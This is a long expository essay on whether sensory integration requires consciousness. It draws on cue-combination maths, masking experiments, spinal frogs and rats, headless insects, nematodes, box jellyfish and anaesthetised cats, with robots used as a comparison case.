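# Sensory integration without consciousness in robots, simple animals and people

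## What is being compared, and what "unconscious" means

Sensory integration is the combining of signals from two or more senses, or from sense and movement, into one estimate or response. People, insects, worms and many robots do it. A state is phenomenally conscious, or experienced, if there is something it is like to be in it, as when a person sees red or feels pain. Philosophers and neuroscientists have long suspected that integration and consciousness are closely tied, partly because experience seems unified. Someone watching a dog bark, for example, experiences a single scene in which the sound comes from the dog.

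A person sees and hears a phone ringing on a cluttered table, walks over and picks it up. A bee flies to a flower it can see and smell. A wheeled robot with a camera and two microphones drives to a charging dock that flashes and beeps. All three have the same task, in which they start with two imperfect clues about where the target is and end up moving in one direction. The person can also say that the phone looked black and sounded shrill. The bee can't describe the flower, and if the robot produced a sentence describing the dock, we still wouldn't know whether it had experienced anything. Is the successful approach alone any evidence that the bee or the robot experiences its target?

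In *What Do Unconscious Processes in Humans Tell Us About Sentience?*, a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, Waldhorn (2019) argued that if a function can run unconsciously in humans, then the function by itself may be no evidence of consciousness in another animal. The simplest example is the withdrawal reflex, which may make a comatose patient pull back a leg when a doctor pinches it. Waldhorn also noted that a function that can run unconsciously doesn't necessarily do so usually, and that a sophisticated version may not be able to run unconsciously even if a simple one can. People may take in single words without noticing them, but nobody has shown that they can read a long philosophy text unconsciously.

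### Experience and its usual companions

In an ordinary waking adult, experience arrives together with several other things, and it is easy to mistake one of them for it.

Wakefulness is a matter of arousal. Dreamers have experiences while asleep. Sleepwalkers may be the reverse case, since they can find their way through familiar places and use tools, and Waldhorn counts this as unconscious navigation *if* sleepwalking is a non-conscious state. (It is a real "if". Parts of a sleepwalker's brain are awake.)

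Attention is the selection of some signals for further processing at the expense of others. *A spatially collocated sound thrusts a flash into awareness* (2015) cites experiments that separate attention from awareness, but notes that the two are closely linked in many situations. Habit complicates the distinction further. A driver who has taken the same route for many years gives the road little attention and afterwards remembers little of the drive. Waldhorn still declines to call the driving unconscious, because the driver knows where the car is going and can change the destination.

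Self-awareness is the ability to represent oneself as oneself. Feeling a toothache does not seem to require it. Higher-order theories hold that a state becomes conscious only when another state in the same mind represents it, but representing a toothache is much simpler than reflecting on who has it.

The ability to report is the hardest to separate from experience, because laboratories depend on it. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) define conscious processing as a reportable subjective experience. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1995 that there are two kinds of consciousness, phenomenal consciousness and "access" consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, report and the flexible control of behaviour. On some later theories, a person can have an experience and sincerely deny it. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*,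 reject Block's distinction. They treat phenomenal content and access as two conditions that every experience has to meet, and add that an AI system could have access to its own internal states without being conscious.

This dispute matters more for bees than for people because bees can't report whether they experienced a stimulus. Experimenters studying people can use such reports as a stand-in for experience and argue about the borderline cases later.

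### The standard rule for combining two senses

In *Multisensory integration*, Bortolotti, Pinna and colleagues (2026) give the classical definition of the term as a neural process that combines information from different senses to make the resulting percept more salient and reliable. They note that it happens at many levels of the nervous system, from the superior colliculus (a midbrain structure) to the primary sensory areas of the cortex. Read strictly, the words "neural" and "percept" would rule out robots. The broader wording, "one estimate or response", does not exclude them.

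The standard rule has the form of a weighted average. Write V and A for the visual and auditory estimates of a target's direction, and σ for the standard deviation of each, that is, how widely the estimates scatter over many attempts. The variance is σ², and each estimate gets a weight in proportion to the inverse of its variance:

combined estimate = w_V · V + w_A · A

w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_A²), and w_A = 1 − w_V

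Suppose sight puts the target at 10° to the right with a standard deviation of 2°, and hearing puts it at 16° with a standard deviation of 4°. The variances are 4 and 16, so their inverses are 0.25 and 0.0625. Dividing each inverse by their sum gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 10° + 0.2 × 16° = 11.2°. Its variance is 1/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 3.2, so its standard deviation is about 1.8°, a little better than sight alone even though hearing is much less precise here. The gain is greatest when the two senses are equally precise, which reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √2. No other weighting gives a smaller variance as long as the errors of the two senses are independent.

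People come close to this. Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, flashed blobs of light for 15 milliseconds, played clicks of 1.5 milliseconds, and asked observers which of two successive presentations lay further left. Observers could place the click to within about 6°, and the light to within about 1° for the smallest, sharpest blob and about 20° for the largest, most blurred one. They were then given light and click together, sometimes with the light up to 5° to one side of centre and the click equally far to the other. When the blob was sharp, the perceived position followed the light, as in the ordinary ventriloquist effect, where a voice seems to come from the puppet's mouth. It followed the click when the blob was very blurred, and was roughly the average of the two positions at intermediate levels of blur. The rule predicted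 all this from the single-sense measurements, with no free parameters. It also predicted the gain in precision. In the condition where sight and hearing were most similar in precision, six observers were on average 1.425 times as precise with both senses as with one, against a predicted 1.414.

The earlier result came from only six trained observers, and a larger study only partly confirmed it. Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, ran a preregistered replication with 36 people. The scatter of their judgements shrank as the rule predicts, but they gave sight significantly more weight than it prescribes. The rule also shouldn't be applied to signals from different sources, such as a dog on the left and a doorbell on the right, because averaging their positions would be a mistake. The model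 in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (2007) therefore first infers whether two signals share a source, and combines them only if they do. So the rule is a good approximation for signals that lie close together, but it doesn't hold in every case.

The equations take two estimates and two variances and produce one estimate and one variance. None of these quantities represents experience. Alais and Burr's observers saw the light and heard the click, but the equations would be the same if they had not, and a programmer can write them in a few lines.

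### Spatial awareness, and three ways of being alike

Two literatures use the word "awareness" in nearly opposite ways. Psychologists who study perception mostly treat it as a synonym for consciousness. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) apply it to artificial systems to avoid the question of consciousness. They use it to mean what a system can take in, keep and draw on when it acts towards a goal. Their precedent is "situation awareness" in aviation, which describes how a crew registers what matters around the aircraft, interprets it and anticipates what comes next, without implying that the crew has a group experience.

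Spatial awareness in this functional sense means detecting distance, direction and one's own position, and using them to guide action. The person, the bee and the robot all have it, but having it does not imply conscious experience.

They may have it by very different means, though. A functional analogue is a process in another system that does the same job, whatever it is made of and whether it evolved or was built. "The same job" can mean similar behaviour, similar computation or similar wiring, and it is easy to switch between these meanings without noticing.

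Matching behaviour on one measure is weak evidence that two systems perform the same computation. In the earlier example, the target is at 10° by sight and 16° by hearing. A robot that never combines the two signals might follow its camera on 80 per cent of trips and its microphones on the other 20 per cent. Its average heading would be 11.2°, the same as that of a person who blends the signals perfectly. But the robot's headings would have a standard deviation of about 3.5°, compared with 1.8° for the person. Alais and Burr cared so much about precision because switching between senses cannot make headings more precise than the better sense alone.

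Matching computations are little evidence of matching wiring. *Correlation detection as a stimulus computable account for audiovisual perception* (2025) describes a population of simple units, each taking in sight and sound from one direction in space. Dividing each unit's output by the population total and averaging over time gives the same result as the inverse-variance rule. A processor can get that result without such a population by doing the arithmetic directly.

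Which kind of likeness would count towards experience depends on the theory. Functionalists think that mental states are defined by the role they play, so for them a close enough match in organisation could be enough. Meertens and colleagues report Block's suggestion that experience may also require a biological condition below the level of computation. If so, two systems could run the same computation while only one of them felt anything.

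### Testing for perception without experience

Unconscious processing, also called subconscious or nonconscious processing, occurs when a stimulus affects a subject's behaviour or brain without the subject experiencing it. To demonstrate it, an experimenter has to show both that the stimulus had an effect and that the person did not experience it, and the second is much harder to show.

The usual tool is masking, which hides a stimulus from awareness, typically by showing it very briefly and following it with another. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), in which 32 researchers from rival camps tried to agree on methods, gives an example. A digit appears for perhaps 10 or 20 milliseconds and a mask covers it. Then a second digit appears in plain view, and the participant says whether it is larger or smaller than 5. If answers come faster when the hidden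 digit was on the same side of 5 as the visible one, the brain must have processed the hidden digit at least far enough to register whether it was larger or smaller than 5.

A subjective measure of whether someone saw a stimulus relies on the participant's own report. Most of the group favoured a four-step scale that runs from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" and an almost clear image to a clear one. An objective measure uses a task with a right answer, such as judging whether a hidden digit was larger or smaller than 5, and participants guess if they have to. Someone who scores no better than chance counts as not having perceived the digit.

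These two measures often disagree. People say they saw nothing and then guess right more often than chance would predict. One explanation is that they did see something, faintly, and are cautious about saying so. Stockart and colleagues call this the criterion problem. In an invented example, one participant says "seen" on 69 per cent of the trials with a stimulus and on 31 per cent of the blank trials. Another says it on only 31 per cent of stimulus trials and 7 per cent of blank ones. Both have a sensitivity of about 1 on the standard index, d′, which converts the two rates into standard-deviation units and subtracts the second from the first. The participants may differ only in how much evidence they want before they say yes.

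The other explanation is that unconscious processing produces the correct guesses, in which case the objective measure is too strict a test of unawareness. Stockart and colleagues concede that there is currently no definitive way to tell which explanation is right.

Chance performance doesn't prove unawareness either. A participant who glimpsed the eyes in a masked photograph may still be unable to tell whether the face was male or female. Boredom and tiredness also lower scores, even when participants saw the image. And experimenters often run too few trials of the awareness test. A reanalysis of 12 studies found an average of about 82 trials for the objective measure of awareness and about 335 for the supposedly unconscious effect, so the awareness test could easily miss a little residual awareness. Excluding participants who score above chance doesn't solve this, because some of those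 who remain were aware but unlucky on the test.

In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips thinks better experiments mostly won't settle the matter. Phillips argues that even if every laboratory followed the group's recommendations, people would still deny awareness while performing above chance, in masking, in blindsight (a condition that follows damage to the visual cortex) and elsewhere. One side would still call this unconscious perception, the other would call it weak experience, and both could account for all the data. That seems right as far as it goes, but the experiments are still useful, because a result that holds up on both measures is harder to explain away than one that rests on a single measure. Since "unseen" in a paper's title always means unseen by some test, it is worth checking which test was used.

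### Unperceived, or merely unnoticed

A filmgoer hears an actor's voice coming from the screen even though the loudspeakers are elsewhere. The filmgoer sees the lips and hears the voice, so this integration is unconscious only in the sense that the combining goes unnoticed. The results of Alais and Burr are also of this kind, and they leave open whether a brain could do the same with a light that the person did not see.

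In their 2014 review *Information integration without awareness*, Mudrik, Faivre and Koch reserve "unconscious" for cases where the stimulus itself never reaches awareness, and call the filmgoer's case implicit. The distinction matters for any argument from people to bees. Implicit integration shows that the arithmetic needs no conscious supervision, but not that it could run in a creature with no experience at all, because people in every such demonstration were conscious of the signals themselves. Evidence for the stronger claim requires at least one signal, and ideally both, to go unperceived. *Semantic and spatial congruency mould audiovisual integration depending on perceptual awareness* (Delong and Noppeney, 2021) reports an experiment with one such signal, in which pictures that people rated invisible still shifted where they heard sounds.

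### A theory on which combining distant senses needs consciousness

Global workspace theory gives a reason to expect such experiments to fail, because it suggests that combining distant senses should need consciousness. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* (2023) describes a brain with many specialised processors that work in parallel and unconsciously, each within its own restricted network. A content becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to many of these processors. In the neuronal version of the theory, the workspace is a network of neurons with long-range connections, dense in the prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate cortices, and it carries only a few items at a time. The early visual and auditory areas are different processors, some distance apart. *Invisible Flashes Alter Perceived Sound Location* (2018) therefore reasons that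 a signal the person is aware of should be able to influence the processing of another sense, while one the person is unaware of should stay largely within its own sensory system.

The prediction is hard to test. Suppose a sound that a person clearly hears affects the processing of a flash they do not see. Mudrik, Faivre and Koch pointed out that the theory can explain this, because the workspace would broadcast the sound everywhere, including to the visual areas that process the flash. They concluded that only an experiment with both stimuli hidden would be a true test, and in 2014 they could find none in people who were awake. An unseen picture that shifts where a person hears a sound is harder for the theory to explain, because the unconscious signal is then the one affecting another sense.

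Evidence from people also challenges the theory. When participants don't have to report what they see, activity in the prefrontal cortex drops substantially, although some prefrontal involvement remains. Mudrik and colleagues take this to mean that the claim about "global" activity needs revising. *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision* (2025) describes unconscious content in fronto-parietal cortex, which the theory did not predict.

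Even if the prediction held for all humans, it would not carry over directly to the bee or the robot, because it concerns a brain that processes sight and hearing in separate areas and joins them through a broadcast. In a robot, an engineer can wire the camera and microphones to the same chip.

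## Severed spinal cords, nematode worms and box jellyfish

A frog can combine touch with the sense of its own posture even without its brain. If an experimenter cuts the spinal cord just behind the skull and later puts a drop of acid on the frog's flank, the frog wipes the acid off with a hind leg. Physiologists call this animal a spinal frog. Paton, a doctor in Canada West, described one in *Experiments in Reference to Section II. of a Paper* (1858). Paton cut the cord, removed all the nervous matter in front of the cut and left the frog in shallow water until the effects of the operation had worn off. When Paton pricked the right side of the lower back with a needle, the frog raised its right hind foot and passed its toes over the spot. When Paton pricked the left side, it raised the left foot. When Paton pricked the right shoulder, the right hind leg reached forward to the spot.

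### Pflüger, Lotze and Huxley

The experiment that started the argument was harder to dismiss as a reflex. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the textbook version. The experimenter hangs up a brainless frog, touches its thigh with paper soaked in acetic acid and notes which foot the frog wipes with. The experimenter then washes off the acid, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and applies the acid again. The frog typically wipes with the other foot, or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

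The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published this result in 1853 and concluded that the spinal cord produces its own consciousness, separate from the brain's. According to Huxley, in *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870), Pflüger held that a kitten with a divided cord has two souls, one in the front half, which cries, runs and bites, and one in the back half, which feels and wills just as much.

The philosopher and psychologist Rudolph Lotze soon replied that the nervous system had learned these movements while the frog still had its brain, and that the cord afterwards repeated them mechanically, without feeling. But spinal frogs can cope with positions they are unlikely to have been in before. Huxley reported that if someone holds the irritated leg up at a right angle to the body, the other leg gradually rises to match it and rubs the acid away. Lotze's explanation fails if the cord stores a list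 of practised movements, but it could still be right if the cord stores something more general, such as a rule for bringing a foot to any point on the skin. A frog could get such a rule from evolution as easily as from practice.

Pflüger's chief ally in Britain, G. H. Lewes, was confident he could produce in a spinal frog any outward sign of feeling that an intact frog shows. He argued that either the spinal frog feels, or behaviour gives us no reason to think that any animal does. T. H. Huxley more or less took the second option. In his 1874 address *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* he began with a man whose spinal cord has been cut in an accident. If someone tickles the soles of the man's feet, his legs draw up vigorously, but he feels nothing. Huxley inferred that the lower part of the man's cord has no consciousness, that a frog's cord is unlikely to have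 any if a man's has none, and that the wiping frog is therefore "a mere insensible machine".

If so, purposive movement doesn't require consciousness, and Huxley thought this might also hold for whole animals, including people. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting it. He also used the frog to interpret the case of a French sergeant with a head wound, who had spells lasting 15 to 30 hours. During them the sergeant walked, dressed, smoked and felt his way round obstacles, but showed no sign of pain when pins were stuck in his skin. Nobody could get direct evidence of whether he was conscious during these spells, but Huxley argued from the frog that he might not have been.

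Huxley saw a gap in this argument. The man with the injured cord speaks with a mouth that his brain controls, so when he says that he feels nothing in his feet, this shows only that no sensation from them reaches his brain, which Pflüger never disputed. Huxley granted that logic could not refute someone who insisted that the lower cord had a separate consciousness but no way to express it. He relied instead on a legal maxim that treats what does not appear as if it does not exist.

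William James thought the two sides could argue forever, since one could reason that the cord feels because it acts intelligently, and the other that the brain is mechanical because the cord is. Physiologists eventually settled on the mechanical view, but according to Klein this was because research on reflexes was flourishing, not because an experiment had decided the matter.

### What the wipe takes into account

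In 1980 Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman published *The spinal frog takes into account the scheme of its body during the wiping reflex*. They put an irritant on a spinal frog's forelimb and then moved the forelimb relative to the body. The hind leg went to where the irritated skin now was.

This requires integration because the target moves when the arm does. If the irritant is on the elbow and the upper arm is 2 cm long, the target is 2 cm in front of the shoulder when the arm points straight ahead, and 2 cm to the side of the shoulder when the arm points out to the side. The acid stimulates the same patch of skin in both positions, which are 2√2 cm, or about 2.8 cm, apart. So the cord can't direct the foot to the right place using the signal from the skin alone. It has to combine that signal with signals about the angles of the joints, which provide the sense of limb position that physiologists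 call proprioception. The hind leg also has several joints, so many postures would put the foot in the right place, and the cord has to produce one of them.

This counts as sensory integration. It is also a modest form of spatial awareness in the functional sense, limited to the frog's own body and the reach of its legs.

Irritating different regions of skin triggers different forms of wipe. Irritation near the border between two regions occasionally triggers a hybrid, in which the upper joints of the leg follow one form, the lower joints follow the other, and the foot misses. Intact frogs sometimes make the same mistake, so we can't attribute it to the missing brain.

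### Learning with the brain cut off

A frog's wiping reflex might be entirely inherited, but *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects* (Horridge, 1962) reported that headless cockroaches and locusts can learn from the consequences of their own movements, which psychologists for much of the twentieth century assumed took a brain. Horridge suspended a headless insect so that one leg received repeated electric shocks for as long as it hung low, and over the session the leg came to stay up. A second headless insect received the same shocks at the same moments, wherever its own leg was. When he later made the shocks depend on each insect's own leg position, those whose earlier shocks had also depended on position received fewer. The effect carried over to a leg on a different body segment. Horridge concluded that the ventral ganglia, the clusters of nerve cells along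 an insect's underside, can associate a leg position with a shock.

Psychologists call the first insect the master and the second a yoked control. Shocks tire muscles and make nerves more excitable equally in both insects. If only the master changes in the right way, the cause should be the relation between its position and the shock.

Rats with severed spinal cords show the same effect, but for years many learning theorists did not believe it. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012) explain why in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*. In the standard set-up, the rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging free and an electrode taped to one paw. When that leg drops, the electrode touches a salt solution and completes a circuit. A shock to the shin muscle then makes the leg flex, which lifts the electrode out and ends the shock. A yoked rat gets a shock whenever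 this master rat does.

Critics pointed out that two mechanical legs could produce a difference between master and yoked animals without learning anything. Each leg would kick when shocked and then sink back at a slightly variable speed. The master's leg would leave the solution as soon as it touched it, but if the yoked leg sank first, it would lie in the solution until the master's leg arrived and triggered the next shock. The master would therefore spend less time in the solution and appear to have learned.

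Grau and colleagues therefore measured how long the leg stayed up each time. For each minute of training they calculated

mean flexion duration = (60 − seconds in solution) / (number of flexions + 1)

For example, a leg that spends 6 seconds in the solution and flexes 8 times scores 54/9, or 6 seconds. If it later spends 2 seconds in the solution and flexes once, it scores 58/2, or 29 seconds. A mechanical master leg would flex more often than its partner, so its score should, if anything, be lower. In the real rats, the masters' flexions grew longer over the 30 minutes of training, but the yoked rats' did not. Delaying the start of the shock by a tenth of a second disrupted the learning, while delaying only the end made no difference. The cord seems to link the leg's position to the start of the shock, which again means combining proprioception with another signal.

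ScienceAlert reported a later experiment on mice in which researchers swapped the two animals' roles after a day to check that the change was more than a temporary adjustment.

This learning is real but narrow. The same shock can't train the leg to extend, and Grau and colleagues accept that it is a modified reflex, quite unlike a rat's ability to learn any of many actions for any of many rewards. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trained response survived when experimenters later numbed the cord, cut the nerve to the muscle, or removed the part of the cord that the learning depends on. Unexpectedly, part of the change was at the junction between nerve and muscle, which had become more responsive. Stimulating the nerve and muscle together produced longer flexions without any input from the cord.

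I don't know of anyone who thinks that the junction between a nerve and a muscle has experiences.

But these experiments measure learning by how long the leg stays up, and a nerve and a muscle can lengthen that time by themselves.

### Helplessness without a brain

Some dogs that had received many uncontrollable electric shocks later failed to learn to escape shocks they could have avoided. This effect looks very much like despair. Seligman and Maier named it learned helplessness, according to *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*.

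It also occurs below the cut in a severed spinal cord. In a second round of the rat experiment, Grau and colleagues gave every animal shocks that depended on its own leg position. Rats that had never been shocked learned to keep the leg up, and former masters learned a little faster. The formerly yoked rats did not learn. Their legs still responded, flexing more often than the other rats' legs, but the flexions never grew longer. Six minutes of uncontrollable shock, or about 180 pulses, blocked learning for up to 48 hours. Shocks to the other leg or to the tail had the same effect.

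The timing of the shocks matters too. According to Grau and colleagues' later review, 180 shocks impair learning whether they come at regular or irregular intervals, but with 900 shocks, only irregular ones do. This holds even when half of the regular shocks go to the leg and half to the tail, so the cord must be sensitive to a rhythm that runs across two parts of the body. This sensitivity probably comes from a circuit that generates the rhythm of stepping. When researchers cut the cord between that circuit and the part responsible for the learning, regular shocks became as harmful as irregular ones.

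Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, note that experimenters have also induced learned helplessness in decapitated cockroaches. They conclude that apparent misery is not necessarily evidence of sentience, although they think it increasingly probable that insects have some form of experience. They add that antidepressants relieve learned helplessness in some intact insects but are unlikely to do so in an animal with a disconnected brain.

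That would be a useful test, but a related one has already failed to separate the two. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, temporarily reverses the learning deficit both in intact rats and in rats with severed cords. A drug that relieves "helplessness" may simply be acting on a chemical that brains and spinal cords share.

### A worm between a smell and a barrier

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a whole animal, unlike a severed spinal cord or a headless cockroach. It is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped the connections between these neurons, and researchers have used the map to drive a simulated fly body.

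In *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans*, Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016) put worms inside a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which can kill a worm by drying it out. Outside the ring they put diacetyl, whose buttery smell attracts worms looking for food. A worm had to cross the ring to reach it.

One pair of sensory neurons responds to the smell and promotes approach, while another responds to the sugar and makes the worm back away. A third type of neuron, further along the circuit, releases a chemical called tyramine, which makes the sugar-sensing neurons more sensitive. Going without food suppresses the tyramine signal, so the barrier deters hungry worms less and more of them cross.

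As a rough summary, write S for the strength of the smell, B for the strength of the barrier and g for the sensitivity that tyramine controls. The worm tends to cross when

S > g · B

With S = 6, B = 4 and g = 2, the right-hand side is 8 and the worm tends to stay. If hunger lowers g to 1, the right-hand side falls to 4 and the worm tends to go. The weights here reflect what the worm needs, whereas the inverse-variance rule for sight and hearing weights each sense by its precision.

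Chittka and colleagues mention that researchers have explored trade-offs like this one as indicators of sentience, and of pain in particular. The idea is that an animal which accepts more harm when the reward matters more must be comparing the two in a common currency. The worm produces at least a simple version of this behaviour by turning the sensitivity of one pair of neurons up or down. It doesn't need a model of the space around it, which Andrew Barron and Colin Klein, who defend consciousness in insects, think nematodes lack.

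### A jellyfish that learns from collisions

The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* is about a centimetre across and hunts among mangrove roots in the Caribbean. It has 24 eyes but no central brain. The eyes are in four clusters, called rhopalia, each with six eyes and roughly a thousand neurons. In murky water a distant root looks fainter than a near one, so the animal can use contrast to judge when to turn away.

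Bielecki, Dam Nielsen and colleagues (2023), in *Associative learning in the box jellyfish Tripedalia cystophora*, made that cue misleading. They put jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on its wall. The grey stripes were close but had the low contrast of distant roots, and at first the animals kept bumping into them. Over seven and a half minutes, the jellyfish increased their average distance from the wall by about 50 per cent, halved their contacts with it and quadrupled their successful turns away from it. Jellyfish in a plain grey tank, where they could hit the wall but saw no stripes, did not improve.

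The team then removed single rhopalia and showed them moving grey bars. At first the rhopalia responded as if the bars were distant and sent no signal to turn. After the researchers paired the bars with weak electric pulses, as a substitute for collisions, the rhopalia began to respond to the bars with the signals that would make a whole jellyfish swerve. So a detached cluster of a thousand neurons can learn to link something it sees to a substitute for touch. The relation between the two senses changes with hunger in the worm, while in the jellyfish it changes with what has happened to the animal, which may or may not involve feeling.

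### The charge of credulousness

All of these systems respond in ways that, in people, usually accompany a feeling. The philosopher Michael Tye has proposed the principle "same effect, same cause" for such cases. If pain makes people avoid something, and an animal avoids it in the same way, we may infer that pain is the cause in the animal too, unless we have reason to think otherwise.

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) argues that the principle makes us credulous unless we pay strict attention to that last condition. Learned avoidance often has a conscious cause in people, but it also occurs in the disconnected spinal cords of rats and in the nematode *C. elegans*. Birch objects to inferring consciousness from this behaviour without looking at the mechanisms behind it, though he does not rule out that the cords or nematodes are conscious.

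How strongly learned avoidance supports the presence of experience depends on how often systems without experience would learn it too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that someone is 50 per cent confident that bees have experiences, and then discovers that bees learn to avoid things that hurt them. Suppose also that 95 per cent of creatures with experience would learn this. If only 10 per cent of comparable systems without experience would learn it, the probability that bees have experiences rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 per cent. If 80 per cent would, it rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent. The cases of severed spinal cords and headless cockroaches appear to raise the estimate for systems without experience, which makes learned avoidance weak evidence.

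But severed cords raise the figure only if they feel nothing, and nobody has shown that. Pflüger could object that we have simply assumed it, and that the argument depends entirely on it. Someone who thought the figures of 10 and 80 per cent equally likely should use 45 per cent, and would end up about 68 per cent confident that the bee feels something. So doubt about whether cords feel is enough to weaken the evidence for feeling in bees, though not to remove it. Arguing that bees probably feel nothing *because* cords manage without feeling would require knowing that cords don't feel.

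Learning the mechanism doesn't settle whether the cord is conscious. We can explain the rat's longer flexions without mentioning pain, but we might be able to give a complete account of the neurons in a human brain without mentioning it either, which is Lewes's dilemma again. Theories of consciousness in people give us a better reason to think the cord is unconscious. Even in the midbrain theory, which Birch describes as one of the less demanding, the basis of experience is in a part of the brain that a spinal frog does not have. These theories could be wrong, but they differ a great deal, so the fact that neither the midbrain theory nor global workspace theory supports a feeling cord is some evidence against one.

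Unlike a severed spinal cord, the worm and the jellyfish are whole animals, and their nervous systems are so different from ours that the absence of a midbrain tells us very little about whether they have experiences. A few hundred or a few thousand neurons are enough for them to trade one sense off against another or to learn a link between two senses. Using them as examples of integration *without* experience also requires assuming that they have none, and that assumption has much less support than the same assumption about a severed cord.

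## Sight and sound combined in anaesthetised cats and unaware people

Researchers have better options with mammals than with box jellyfish, which can't tell us whether they saw the stripes. They can anaesthetise a cat, whose brain is built much more like ours, and record its neurons' activity. They can also hide signals from people and ask them afterwards whether they noticed anything.

### Neurons that respond to light and sound

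The superior colliculus turns the eyes, ears and head towards a new event. Its deeper layers contain maps of visual space, auditory space and the body surface. These maps line up, so a flash and a bang from the same place excite the same patch of cells, and many of those cells respond to more than one sense. Meredith and Stein (1986), in *Visual, auditory, and somatosensory convergence on cells in superior colliculus*, compared the cells' responses to single and combined signals. Some combinations produced many more impulses than either signal alone (enhancement), and others produced fewer (depression). Most of the cells sent their output towards the parts of the brainstem and spinal cord that control movement.

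*The normal environment delays the development of multisensory integration* gives the usual measure of enhancement. Write C for the average number of impulses in response to the combined signals, and S_max for the average number in response to whichever single signal works better:

enhancement = 100% × (C − S_max) / S_max

Smyre, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability alters multisensory responses by modulating unisensory inputs*, recorded from 50 such neurons in two anaesthetised cats. On average, a burst of noise produced 3.9 impulses, a bar of light 3.6, and the two together 8.6. Putting these averages into the formula gives 100% × (8.6 − 3.9)/3.9, or about 121 per cent. The combined response was also larger than the sum of the two separate responses (7.5).

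However, the formula can give a positive result for a cell that doesn't combine the two signals. For example, a cell might give either 2 or 6 impulses to a light, equally often, and do the same for a sound, so that its average for each is 4. If it simply follows the stronger signal when both arrive, it will give 6 impulses three times out of four and 2 the rest of the time. Its average will then be 5, which is an enhancement of 25 per cent by the formula. Smyre and colleagues therefore used this "stronger of the two" response as their baseline, and the neurons still exceeded it by 67 per cent on average.

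The percentage gain is usually largest when the separate signals are weak. A cell that goes from 1 impulse to 4 has gained 300 per cent, while one that goes from 10 to 14 has gained only 40 per cent. According to *Convergent approaches toward the study of multisensory perception*, large gains also typically require the light and the sound to come from nearly the same place at nearly the same time.

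The gain from combining two signals depends on when the brain responds to each. Meredith, Nemitz and Stein (1987), in *Determinants of multisensory integration in superior colliculus neurons. I. Temporal factors*, found the greatest gain when a cell's peak responses to the two signals overlapped. As the peaks moved apart, the gain shrank to zero, and with still longer gaps it often turned into depression. In the cats that Smyre and colleagues studied, the response to sound began after about 16 milliseconds and the response to light after about 65. Sound travels 17 metres in roughly the 49 milliseconds between them, so if a dog barks 17 metres away, the two responses start together. Each response lasts over 100 milliseconds, so they also overlap when the dog is much closer.

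Colliculus cells depend on both the cortex and experience to enhance their responses to combined sights and sounds. *Visual Distractors Disrupt Audiovisual Integration Regardless of Stimulus Complexity* describes an experiment in which researchers switched off one region of an anaesthetised cat's cortex. The colliculus cells still responded to both senses, but mostly just added the two responses together. *Experience Creates the Multisensory Transform in the Superior Colliculus* reports that cats raised without experience of sights and sounds together show no enhancement.

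### What anaesthesia establishes

These cats' brains probably combined a light with a sound while the cats experienced neither, but the evidence is indirect. Smyre and colleagues gave the cats ketamine, along with a drug that paralyses the muscles. A paralysed cat can't show by its behaviour whether it notices a light, so we have to infer that it doesn't from what the anaesthetic usually does. People given ketamine often report vivid dreams afterwards, so an unresponsive animal may still be having experiences, though they needn't include the light or the sound. Anyone who thinks the midbrain is sufficient for experience has another reason to be cautious, because the colliculus is in the midbrain.

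The drugs may also exaggerate the effect. In awake cats trained to look towards lights and loudspeakers, only 14 of 80 colliculus cells fired more to both signals together than the sum of their responses to each alone, and the average response was 19 per cent below that sum. Populin (2005), in *Anesthetics change the excitation/inhibition balance that governs sensory processing*, argues that anaesthetics shift the balance between excitation and inhibition in the cat's colliculus. But the combining isn't an artefact of the drugs. *Multisensory integration in the mammalian brain* notes that researchers later found similar neurons in monkeys and in alert cats. The awake cats also reacted faster to both signals together. In a typical session, their eyes began moving towards a light after 188 milliseconds, a sound after 213, and both together after 126.

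These recordings show at most that single cells can combine two signals without experience. Because an anaesthetised cat doesn't look anywhere, they can't show whether an animal could use the result without experience. The best evidence on that question comes from people who are awake.

### Hiding one signal

Besides masking a picture, experimenters can hide it by continuous flash suppression. They show the picture to one eye and a stream of bright, changing patterns to the other, and for some time the person sees only the patterns. *A spatially collocated sound thrusts a flash into awareness* reports such an experiment with 23 people. On each trial a beep came from the left or the right while a small disc flashed on the left, on the right or in the centre. The participants said where the flash was and whether they had seen it. The experimenters had adjusted the disc's brightness so that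 people would judge about half of the flashes invisible.

People called the flash visible 1.8 percentage points more often when the beep came from the same side as the flash than when it came from the other side. The effect was small but fairly consistent from person to person. The experiment had no trials without a flash, so it can't completely separate better seeing from a greater willingness to say "visible".

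The beep also shifted the reported position of the flash towards the beep, most strongly when people judged the flash invisible. This could be unconscious integration, but people who saw nothing and still had to name a place may instead have named the side the beep came from.

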